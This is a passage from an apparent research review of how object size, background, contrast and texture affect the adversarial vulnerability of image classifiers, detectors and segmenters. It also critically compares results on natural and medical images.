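Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, made the L-infinity comparison on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with masks. They tested whether a network that can use only a small part of each picture is less sensitive to the background. A standard convolutional network averages its final grid of features over all positions. Top-GAP uses a finer grid and averages only the k highest values for each class, and a penalty during training pushes the rest towards zero. This limits how much of the grid the network uses but doesn't change the size of the birds.

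The researchers ran FGSM at 1/255 twice, once on the bird's pixels and once on all the others. From the results they calculated

attack distance = (error rate after attacking the object) − (error rate after attacking the background)

| Network | Standard version | Size-constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.078 | 0.132 |

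For the standard ResNet-18, attacking the bird produced an error rate 2.2 percentage points higher than attacking the background. Pictures that the network misclassified before any attack count in both error rates, so they largely cancel out in the difference.

In Nieradzik and colleagues' results, standard networks seem to rely more on the average bird pixel than on the average background pixel, at least where the bird fills less than half the picture. The researchers conclude that these networks concentrate on all pixels equally, but they report no adjustment for the size of the two regions. If a bird fills a fifth of the picture, the background attack changes four times as many pixels as the bird attack. If all pixels were equally important, the background attack would do far more damage and the attack distance would be negative, but the distance is slightly above zero.

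The distance can also be small because both attacks nearly always succeed. If one fools a network on 98% of pictures and the other on 96%, the distance is 0.02, even if one region needs a much larger perturbation than the other. This may have happened here, since a PGD attack on the whole image, also at 1/255, reduced accuracy on the birds to 0% for the standard EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18 and to 3% for the standard ConvNeXt-tiny. The constrained versions kept between 4% and 16%. Their larger attack distances may come partly from this greater resistance, which leaves more room for the two error rates to differ. Reporting those error rates separately, or the minimum perturbation for each region, would show whether this explains the small distances.

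FGSM may also be too weak to test the constrained networks properly. On CIFAR-10, a constrained network labelled 51.7% of images correctly after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 but only 31.3% after 50 steps, so the 20-step attack overstated its robustness.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that Top-GAP shifts sensitivity towards the object. It doesn't compare photographs of small birds with photographs of large ones, so it can't show whether small objects make classifiers easier to fool.

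### How the surroundings influence the label

Networks use an object's background because it often helps them predict the label. Water makes a ship more likely, so a network that has learned this can sometimes guess the label without seeing the ship. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that the correct class is often among a network's top five guesses when only the background is visible. Recognition also declines as the background becomes less semantically related to the object.

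An attacker can exploit a model's reliance on background without altering the object itself. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, attacked YOLOv2, a network that both locates and labels objects. They placed a computed patch covering less than 6% of the image in one corner, using only pictures where it didn't overlap the target object. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses objects, dropped from 76.04% to 55.42%. A plain white patch or one filled with random noise did not cause such a drop. Training the detector to rely less on anything outside an object's box made it more resistant. Patches can take any colour, so this threat differs from a faint perturbation.

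A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture under each possible label, then picks the label with the smallest total error. Every pixel counts towards that total, so a large background can outweigh a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that the background accounted for more of the error than the object at every stage of the reconstruction. This could plausibly make small objects vulnerable in this type of classifier, but the idea needs testing with small perturbations.

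### Random noise is a different test

Researchers have also added random noise to the object or the background, but this does not measure adversarial vulnerability. In a linear classifier with weights w, random noise of typical size σ changes the score by only about σ‖w‖₂, because most of the changes cancel out, whereas an adversarial perturbation of size ε changes it by ε‖w‖₁.

Which region is more sensitive can therefore depend on the test. In an invented example, an object has 1,000 pixels with a weight of 3 each, and its background has 4,000 pixels with a weight of 1 each. Noise of size 1 moves the score more through the object (3 × √1,000, or about 95) than through the background (√4,000, or about 63). An adversarial change of the same size moves it more through the background (4,000) than through the object (3,000).

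The largest noise experiment is by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with hand-drawn masks, and added noise at seven strengths from 30/255 to 210/255. Their main measure is

relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

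Here B is accuracy with a noisy background, F is accuracy with a noisy object, and m is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between B and F at that average. If B is 80% and F is 60%, the result is 0.2 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the ship. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, well below ordinary ResNets. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on the background to adversarial vulnerability. A network trained to resist small perturbations can therefore depend heavily on the background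 and still be hard to fool with them.

### Edited and replaced backgrounds

Replacing an image's background can mislead a classifier. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that a suitably chosen replacement can fool models on 87.5% of images. These changes are large and visible, so they don't necessarily show how a classifier responds to small ones.

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, kept the object and used an image generator to redraw everything around it. Seven ordinary networks averaged 97.7% accuracy on the 1,000 original photographs. Accuracy fell to 83.4% with the least favourable coloured background and to 81.6% with textured backgrounds. When the researchers optimised the new background to mislead a ResNet-50, average accuracy dropped to 21.7%. This last test is an attack, but no norm limits how far the background pixels can change. Adversarially trained networks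 resisted the attack better when their training used larger perturbation budgets, but they still lost much of their accuracy on the ordinary background changes.

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited one property at a time in 4,352 animal photographs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two versions of ResNet-50 lost.

| Edit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
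|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Background optimised to mislead | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Object shrunk to 10% of the image | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 25.5 |

The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on most of these edits, which again shows that resistance to small perturbations is different from resistance to visible changes. Even simplifying the background lowered accuracy. Regenerating the picture without changing its complexity lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 2.0 points, so artefacts from the image generator explain little of the loss from simpler backgrounds.

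Shrinking the object to 5% of the image, without any pixel attack, lowered accuracy by an average of 18.3 points across all the models in the main comparison. Differences between classes can't explain this drop, because the edits show the same animal at different sizes. The result supports the suspicion that some of the apparent vulnerability of low-OTI images consists of errors made before the attack. Running PGD on these edited images, and counting only those that a network labels correctly at every size, would test the effect of object size much more directly than any crop.

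### The missing test of foreground-background contrast

No published study appears to have varied only the contrast between an object and its background and then attacked the images. Pan and Zufelt changed global contrast, and Liang and colleagues' OTI formula measures texture.

Research on camouflage is related but addresses different questions. *Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) attributes the difficulty of finding camouflaged objects to their similarity to the background, but these errors occur without an attack. *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterns that hide people from detectors by both matching the colours of the surroundings and attacking the detector, so its results can't separate the effect of the colour match from that of the attack.

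Background-editing benchmarks tend to leave out the most relevant photographs, those in which the object blends into its surroundings. Malik and colleagues began with about 30,000 photographs and halved the set by removing those without a distinct boundary between object and background. They then kept only the 5,505 in which software could separate the object accurately. Objects that blend in are the hardest to separate, so other studies that use automatic masks may also leave them out.

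An experiment could use a dark object and a background that is dark on the left and light on the right, with the same fine texture throughout. Researchers would paste the object onto the dark half and measure the minimum perturbation needed to fool the classifier, then mirror the background and measure again. The object would keep its pixels, size and position, but its surroundings would be light. Global contrast would barely change, because both images would contain almost the same mix of dark and light. Repeating the test with light objects would show whether the object's contrast with its surroundings matters or only the brightness of the surroundings.

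The network would need some training on such composites at every contrast level, because a change in contrast can cause errors even without an attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on low-contrast house numbers got only slightly more than 30% of high-contrast ones right. Researchers should also record the network's confidence before the attack, and attack the object and the background separately as well as together.

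With a perturbation budget of 2/255, an attacker can erase an outline where the object and background differ by up to four brightness levels. A budget of 4/255 raises that limit to eight, but many objects differ from their surroundings by dozens of levels. If contrast matters only because an attacker can erase faint outlines, the experiments should show vulnerability rising sharply for nearly camouflaged objects and changing little for the rest. A steady rise as contrast falls across the whole range would point to another cause, such as the classifier gradually losing confidence as the object becomes fainter.

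## Test results broken down by object size

A classifier assigns one label to each photograph, so testing the effect of object size means comparing different photographs. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a segmenter assigns a class to every pixel, so researchers can attack one picture and compare the results for its small and large objects. Small objects usually fare worse, but they also score lower before any attack, and some common metrics hide errors on small objects while others exaggerate them.

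### Segmentation scores that hide small objects

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For a class such as "bird", IoU is the number of pixels labeled bird in both the prediction and the true mask, divided by the number labeled bird in at least one of them. Mean IoU is the average over classes.

Many images can be combined into one score by pooling, which adds up a class's pixels across all images before dividing, or by scoring each image and averaging the scores. For example, one photograph might show a bird of 100,000 pixels and nine others a bird of 1,000 pixels each. If an attack leaves 90,000 pixels of the large bird correctly marked and erases the nine small birds, the pooled IoU is 90,000/109,000, or 83%, but the average over images is 0.9/10, or 9%. Pixel accuracy on the birds is also 83%, so it doesn't show that nine of the ten birds were lost either.

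Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, compared these scores on 22 adversarially trained segmenters, using everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and street scenes from Cityscapes. They ran ten attacks on every image, with a budget of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for each image. Segmenters trained on an equal mix of perturbed and ordinary images fell to almost zero on every score, which is too low to show a difference between object sizes. Two networks from another research group were the most robust. The table shows the results for the smaller one on PASCAL VOC.

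| Score | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on object pixels | 86.4% | 53.0% |
| Mean IoU, pooled | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| Mean IoU, averaged over images | 74.1% | 13.2% |

The network kept 61% of its original score by the first measure but only 18% by the last. A network with an older design had almost the same average over images under attack (13.3%), but a pooled score of only 5.9%. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the stronger network is more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example pictures, the attacks erased small birds completely but left more of a large one.

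Those pictures are their only direct evidence about size, because they did not sort objects by size and score each group. The gap between the two averages could also have another cause. If a network marks even one pixel as "cat" in a picture without cats, the IoU for "cat" in that picture is 0. A picture with an IoU of 0.95 for the background and 0.85 for a bird averages 0.90. One stray cat pixel cuts that average to 0.60 but hardly changes the pooled score.

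Stray classes probably did lower the average. On the larger network, about 71% of all pixels and 56% of object pixels were still correct under attack. Since 74% of the pixels are background, about 76% of background pixels must also have been correct. A picture with that much of its background correct and its only object erased would average roughly 33%, well above 13%. So vanishing small objects seem to explain only part of the fall. Reporting the share of objects that vanish in each size group would show how large that part is.

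Pixel accuracy over the whole picture is even less informative, because a network that labelled every pixel as background would score 74%. Under attack, the older network labelled 46% of all pixels correctly, but only 9% of object pixels.

### Detectors and small objects

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which rises as the detector finds more of the true objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its label is right and the IoU between its box and the true box reaches a set threshold. Mean average precision averages this score over classes, and often over several IoU thresholds.

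Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, attacked the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO with perturbations of up to 10/255. They computed one set of perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, adjusting them based on RetinaNet's responses, and tested them on 26 detectors. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, medium ones between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96, and large ones more than 96 × 96. The table shows the percentage drop in mean average precision for selected detectors, with the newer ones in the last three rows.

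| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-101) | 28.0 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 20.8 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 11.9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that older detectors lose 10 to 20 percentage points more on small objects than on larger ones, and that the gap is smaller in newer detectors. Most of the older detectors roughly fit this description, but YOLOv3 with the Darknet-53 backbone lost slightly more on large objects. The attack was computed using this detector and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. That doesn't explain the reversal, because the Faster R-CNN lost 37.3% on small objects and 27.7% on large ones.

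The claim about newer detectors is weaker. They lost less at every object size, but for most of them the gap between small and large objects was still about 8 to 13 points, and it often grew in relative terms. The Faster R-CNN in the table lost twice as large a share of its score on small objects as on large ones, and Grounding DINO lost eight times as large a share.

### Relative and absolute losses

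These drops are relative to each detector's score before the attack:

drop = 1 − (score under attack) / (score before attack)

Dividing by the original score adjusts for small objects' lower starting scores. It also excludes errors made before the attack, which some success rates on ImageNet wrongly count as damage. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not give the original scores by size, so readers can't convert the drops into points.

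Measuring losses in relative rather than absolute terms can reverse the conclusion about object size. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) reports scores by object size before and after a full-access attack on COCO photographs, with a budget of 4/255. The table shows three adversarially trained detectors with ResNet-50 backbones.

| Detector | Object size | Before attack | Under attack | Points lost | Share lost |
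|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 15.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | Large | 40.7 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 45% |
| FCOS | Small | 16.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 61% |
| FCOS | Large | 40.8 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 45% |
| DN-DETR | Small | 12.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 58% |
| DN-DETR | Large | 49.6 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 46% |

All three detectors lost more points on large objects but a larger share of their score on small ones. The share is a better measure of vulnerability, because an attack can't make a detector miss an object it would have missed anyway. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* concludes that robustness at each size depends on accuracy before the attack. That explains the order of the scores, but if it were the whole explanation, the share lost should be about the same at every size.

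The table leaves out the ordinarily trained detectors, because the attack cut them to a score of 1.1 or less at every object size.

### Small objects are also fragile without an attack

Average precision, like the F1 score for polyps, can penalise the same error more heavily on a small object. Both detection studies average their size results over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose an attack shifts every box sideways by two pixels. A box 20 pixels wide then has an IoU of 18/22, or 0.82, with the true box, so it counts as wrong at three of the ten thresholds even though the detector has still found the object. A box 100 pixels wide has an IoU of 98/102, or 0.96, and counts as correct at all ten.

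This probably isn't the main reason for the gap among the adversarially trained detectors, because the attacks mostly made them miss objects or mistake background for objects. It could matter more in Nguyen and colleagues' results, which use a single threshold of 0.50 for all sizes combined but not for the separate size groups.

Segmentation scores show a similar pattern on unattacked pictures. *A Performance Increment Strategy for Semantic Segmentation of Low-Resolution Images* (2024) found that mean IoU on road images rose with object size. Cracks, puddles and cats' eyes (small reflectors set into the road) had the lowest scores.

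Sensitivity to noise in general may also explain some of the damage in the detection benchmark. At the same budget of 10/255, random noise lowered Grounding DINO's overall score by 2.5%, and the attack lowered it by 4.1%. For the Faster R-CNN in the table above, the losses were 5.3% and 15.1%. Much of Grounding DINO's small loss might therefore come from this general sensitivity. Without a noise test for each object size, its eightfold ratio is weak evidence that small objects are especially vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

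Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested how ordinary image damage affects detectors that search for objects described in words. After pixelation, the detectors kept a larger share of their score on large COCO objects than on small ones. This is almost inevitable, because pixelation shrinks a picture and then enlarges it again. Shrinking by a factor of eight reduces an object 32 pixels wide to four pixels and one 96 pixels wide to twelve.

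More surprisingly, they found that pixelation did little harm when a picture contained only one object. Robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten. If small objects appear mostly in crowded scenes, some of their apparent fragility could come from the crowding. About 42% of COCO objects are small and 12% of its pictures contain a single object, compared with 10% and 50% in ODinW-13, a group of 13 detection datasets. Detectors were nearly twice as robust on ODinW-13, but that comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of crowding. An attack study could separate them by comparing small and large objects only in pictures with the same number of objects.

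### Patches that cover the object

Saha and colleagues placed an adversarial patch in the corner of each picture. Such patches are usually visible, and an attacker can print one and stick it on a real object.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that can certify some images, which means proving that no patch up to a given size can make the defended classifier return a wrong label, whatever the patch contains and wherever the attacker puts it. The defence places a blank mask over the image in 36 positions, one at a time, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch. If the resulting labels disagree, it adds second masks to find a label that stays the same. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every possible pair of masks.

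Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that receive a certificate. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* classified 83.9% of unattacked images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (2025), a newer defence, still used *PatchCleanser* as its state-of-the-art baseline.

Certified accuracy generally rose with object size, which Xiang and colleagues measured as the area inside the object's bounding boxes. They expected this, because a patch can hide a small object completely. A 32 × 32 patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, and even a plain grey one would hide an object that fits inside it. A faint perturbation leaves the object visible and changes only how the network responds to it, so small objects can be vulnerable to the two attacks for different reasons.

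The certification method makes the size effect stronger than the patch alone would. For a 32 × 32 patch, the formula in *PatchCleanser* gives 64 × 64 pixel masks, because 36 smaller masks could not cover every possible patch position. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, and two can hide 16%. An image whose object is several times larger than the patch can therefore fail certification because two masks hide too much of the object, even though no permitted patch could hide that much.

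Images that the defended classifier mislabels before any attack can't be certified, so these errors also contribute to the size trend. Xiang and colleagues do not report unattacked accuracy by object size. Certification rates also varied by class. They certified 100% of hamster images but only 4% of images showing an Appenzeller, a dog breed, or two of the 50 validation images in that class.

Undefended classifiers fail against patches even when most of the object remains visible. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, an undefended vision transformer labelled 1.7% correctly with a patch at one random position. With ten positions and a longer search, accuracy fell to zero. A small patch at a random position would hide few objects completely, so the patch's content must cause most of these errors.

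A control patch can separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of occlusion. In real-world tests on a detector, *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) used a patch of random noise to check whether the detector could still recognise a partly covered object. The paper counted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the control patch than with the adversarial one. Applying this check to small and large objects would show how much of the size effect comes from occlusion.

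A 32 × 32 patch covers 0.6% of a 416 × 416 picture, and 44.5% of COCO objects are smaller than that, so a patch could often hide an object from a detector. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses figures like these to explain why its defence could certify only a small share of objects. But shrinking the patch to 8 × 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, raised that share by only 2.8 percentage points, even when patches were placed over the objects. The defence examines the picture through overlapping windows 33 pixels wide, so the smaller patch still affects up to 25 windows, compared with 64 for the larger one. As with *PatchCleanser*, some of the difficulty with small objects comes from the method of proof.

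A defence can also remove a small object by mistake. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes filters that scan for suspicious patterns at different scales. If the scale is too coarse for the object, the filter can classify the whole object as an adversarial pattern and mask it out. The proposed defence combines several scales to avoid this.

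### How far the results apply to image classifiers

The detection results support the idea that small objects make classifiers easier to fool, but COCO defines "small" differently. A typical COCO photograph has about 640 × 480 pixels, so a small object covers less than about 0.3% of it and a large one more than 3%. A dog filling 5% of the frame would therefore count as large, yet shrinking animals to that size sharply reduced the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers even without a pixel attack. *Corner Cases* (2025) confirms that ImageNet favours large objects near the centre. Because COCO would count both a dog that fills 10% of a picture and one that fills 50% as large, the detection studies provide little evidence about the difference between them.

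COCO's size groups are also based on an absolute number of pixels. An object of 30 × 30 pixels contains little detail however large the photograph is, so classifiers may be easier to fool on it because it lacks detail rather than because it fills a small share of the picture.

Segmenters may learn small objects less well because the usual training loss counts every pixel equally, which gives an object of 10,000 pixels 100 times the weight of one of 100 pixels. A classifier's loss normally gives each photograph the same weight, regardless of how much of it the object fills. If pixel weighting explains why segmenters are harder to fool on large objects, that result would not carry over to classifiers.

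Xiang and Mittal point out that a detector judges each object mainly from nearby pixels, while a classifier uses the whole picture. A large background could therefore help an attacker more against a classifier than against a detector. That would fit the better results on tightly cropped photographs, but tests on detectors can't confirm it.

Changing how classifiers learn about small objects would be a more direct test. *ForAug* (2025) describes a training method that cuts objects out of photographs and pastes them onto other backgrounds at various sizes. Networks trained this way were more accurate on unattacked pictures, especially those with small objects. Researchers could attack these networks and ordinarily trained ones on the pictures that both classify correctly. If the new training also made small objects harder to attack, their vulnerability would depend at least partly on the training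 data, not on size alone.

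## Comparisons between natural and medical images

Liang and colleagues found that strong texture on an object makes a classifier harder to fool. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about medical images in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They found that very small perturbations could fool medical classifiers, and suggested that complex biological textures were partly responsible.

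### Medical classifiers at very small budgets

Ma and colleagues trained binary classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers attacked each one with full access to the model, using FGSM, BIM, PGD and an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack at budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table shows accuracy at 1/255.

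| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues state that attacks on natural images often need a perturbation larger than 8/255. However, they took that figure from earlier work on targeted attacks and did not measure how large a perturbation their own attacks need on natural images. A targeted attack on ImageNet must force one chosen class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error, as an untargeted attack does. In Pan and Zufelt's contrast experiments, untargeted attacks at 2/255 were enough to reduce the accuracy of undefended ImageNet networks to below 5%. The gap between medical and natural images is therefore probably much smaller than eightfold, and these results alone are only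 weak evidence that a gap exists.

The number of classes doesn't seem to explain why medical classifiers are fragile. When Ma and colleagues added other lung conditions to the X-ray task, attacks became easier. With a perturbation of 0.3/255, FGSM left 16.3% of images correctly labelled with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy before the attack also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%, but far too little to account for this. Having only two classes should, if anything, protect a medical classifier against untargeted attacks. However, the added conditions may be hard to tell apart, so the effect may not come from the number of classes alone.

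### Complex textures or oversized networks

The evidence for the texture explanation is a set of saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the loss. Ma and colleagues show these maps for several images, and the sensitive area is much larger in some of the medical ones than in the natural ones. They suggest that rich textures draw the network's attention to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. A larger sensitive area would help an attacker, just as extra background pixels do in the linear formula. But a saliency map depends on the network as well as the image, and Ma and colleagues did not measure texture in either group. They call this explanation partial, since some natural images also have complex textures.

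They put more weight on network size. ResNet-50 was designed for large collections of natural images, and they argue that it is too complex for a simple diagnostic task and so learns a loss surface that rises steeply around each image. In their plots of the loss under perturbations of up to 8/255, the surface is very sharp around medical images and flat around natural ones. The network's middle layers also responded to medical images with rather simple patterns. However, a steep loss surface is nearly the definition of a fragile network, so the plots confirm the fragility but don't show that network size caused it.

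Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues tested the size explanation by training five networks on the same medical images (*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, 2022). All five labelled at least 95% of unattacked images correctly. The table gives their accuracy under PGD attack.

| Images | Budget | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
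| Chest X-ray | 1/255 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin | 0.1/255 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scan | 2/255 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

The table uses the budgets that gave the widest gap between networks, so it shows the effect at its largest. Even so, the gap is a serious problem for the texture explanation, because one network withstood the attack on most of the X-rays and another on almost none, although the X-rays had the same texture in every column.

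The evidence that network size matters is less clear than the first and last columns suggest. Going from 20 layers to 50 made no consistent difference. The five-layer network also differs from the others in design. It has no shortcuts between layers, and its wide 7 × 7 filters give it about 8.5 million weights, so it is not especially small despite being shallow. After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was the most robust on X-rays and skin, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues did not train the networks on natural images, so their experiment can't show whether network design explains a gap between natural and medical images.

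"Medical images" may also be too broad a category. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran PGD on the same three kinds of task. With a standard ResNet-50, accuracy on skin images fell by 24% at a perturbation size of about 0.3/255 and reached zero at 2.6/255. The retina network lost only 3% at 2.6/255, and the X-ray network was 80.5% accurate at 82/255. These results reverse Ma and colleagues' FGSM results, where the skin classifier held up best.

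The X-ray result is hard to believe, because a budget of 82/255 can erase brightness differences of up to 164 levels. Either the attack failed or the network put nearly every image in the same class. Ma and colleagues' own X-ray classifier is also doubtful, because its AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, was only 61% before any attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Its 94% accuracy may mostly reflect one class being far more common than the other.

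### A side-by-side test

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made the comparison between natural and medical images that Ma and colleagues did not. They used seven radiology datasets and four natural ones (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN), and reduced every task to two classes. They trained the same six networks on each dataset, with the same numbers of training images, and attacked them using FGSM with perturbations of 1/255 to 8/255. The attacks typically raised the loss more on the radiology datasets. This is better evidence that medical classifiers are easier to fool, although the training sets were small (at most 1,750 images) and the rise in loss doesn't measure the smallest perturbation needed to fool a classifier.

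Their explanation doesn't involve texture. They define a dataset's label sharpness as

label sharpness = 1 / (distance between the two most similar images with different labels)

where the distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the images, and the search covers a sample of 1,000. A breast scan with a small tumour can look almost identical to a healthy one, while a ship rarely looks like a frog. Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high in the radiology datasets as in the natural ones. Konz and Mazurowski also prove that, with enough training data, a lower bound on the average minimum perturbation shrinks in proportion as label sharpness grows. The actual minimum could be well above that bound.

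Label sharpness is consistent with the idea that small, faint objects make classifiers easier to fool. A small lesion changes few pixels, so it adds little to the distance between a healthy image and a diseased one. Halving the contrast of every image would halve the distances between them and double the label sharpness. Konz and Mazurowski gave all their images the same range of pixel values, but images with the same range can still differ in how far a typical pixel value is from the average.

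They also tested a dataset of skin photographs. Its label sharpness was near the top of the natural range and below that of every radiology dataset. Its vulnerability was between that of the natural and radiology datasets for some networks and close to that of the natural datasets for others.

### Whether the two texture claims conflict

Ma and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both write about texture and vulnerability, but they made very different comparisons.

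| | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Whole datasets, each with its own classifier | Images within one dataset |
| Main type of attack | Full access | Transfer |
| Number of classes | 2 to 4, against figures for natural images from earlier work | 1,000 |
| Where the texture is | Anywhere in the image | On the object |
| How they assessed it | Example images and saliency maps | Sobel filter |

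Texture could protect an image when it belongs to the object and help an attacker when it belongs to the background, which may resolve much of the apparent conflict. In a photograph of a retina, for example, the signs of disease may be a few small spots, while blood vessels cross the whole picture. Liang and colleagues would expect this image to be vulnerable because the spots would have a low OTI, and Ma and colleagues would expect the same because of the vessels.

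How easily a classifier is fooled also depends on the type of attack. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied how attacks transfer between classifiers of retina photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node tissue. Perturbations could transfer far more readily when both the surrogate and the target were pre-trained on ImageNet, even if their architectures differed. They transferred much less well when the two networks were trained on different medical data. A medical classifier that fails at 1/255 when the attacker has full access to it may therefore withstand a larger transferred perturbation, for reasons unrelated to the image's texture.

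### How a relation can reverse between datasets

Even if both groups had measured texture in the same way, their results could point in opposite directions without either being wrong. Here is an invented example with three images from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Texture intensity | Minimum perturbation (in units of 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Natural | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Natural | 0.15 | 3.0 |
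| Medical | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Medical | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Medical | 0.30 | 0.7 |

Within each dataset, images with more texture need larger perturbations to fool the classifier. But the medical images have more texture on average than the natural images (0.25 against 0.10) and need smaller perturbations (0.5 against 2.5). Comparing only the averages would therefore suggest that texture makes classifiers easier to fool. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, could come from any other difference between the datasets, such as a medical classifier whose scores change more steeply.

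Konz and Mazurowski measured label sharpness rather than texture, and compared datasets rather than images, but the correlation in their data changes sign when only natural datasets are included. At an attack strength of 2/255, the correlation between label sharpness and the damage from an attack was between 0.37 and 0.70 over all 11 datasets, depending on the network. Among the four natural datasets alone, it was between −0.36 and −0.42. Four datasets are too few to establish a negative relation, and the six networks were all tested on the same four. But the positive correlation over all 11 clearly depends heavily on the difference between the radiology and natural datasets, which could have causes other than label sharpness.

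Comparing datasets can't show whether a heavily textured X-ray is easier to attack than a smooth one. The only direct evidence from within a medical dataset supports Liang and colleagues, whose attacks were more effective on polyp images with low OTI.

### Newer studies of texture in medical and other images

Later papers have often repeated the texture explanation without testing it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), for example, restates it in a review of earlier work. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on malaria microscopy, cites other proposed reasons, including highly standardised images and overlapping foreground and background features, which amount to low contrast between the two.

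*T-MLA* (2025) measured texture directly, but in attacks on networks that compress photographs. It compared each photograph's local entropy, which is low in smooth regions, with how much visual detail the attack destroyed. Smoother photographs lost more detail. The correlation was −0.58 on one collection and −0.24 on two others, so entropy accounts for about a third of the variation in the first collection and 6% in each of the others. The direction of the effect matches Liang and colleagues' finding. However, compression networks do not assign labels, and the measured damage may be higher on smooth photographs simply because texture hides noise.

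The closest recent study of texture in medical images is *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, by Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026). Their network detects faint discs in CT scans of a plastic test object and predicts how confident a human would be that a disc is there. They calculated 93 image features, many of them texture measures, for 723 scans before and after an attack. Most features hardly changed. The main exception was cluster shade, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of neighbouring grey levels is, which rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the confidence rating and 20% in successful Carlini-Wagner attacks. However, cluster shade can be close to zero, in which case a tiny change produces a large percentage.

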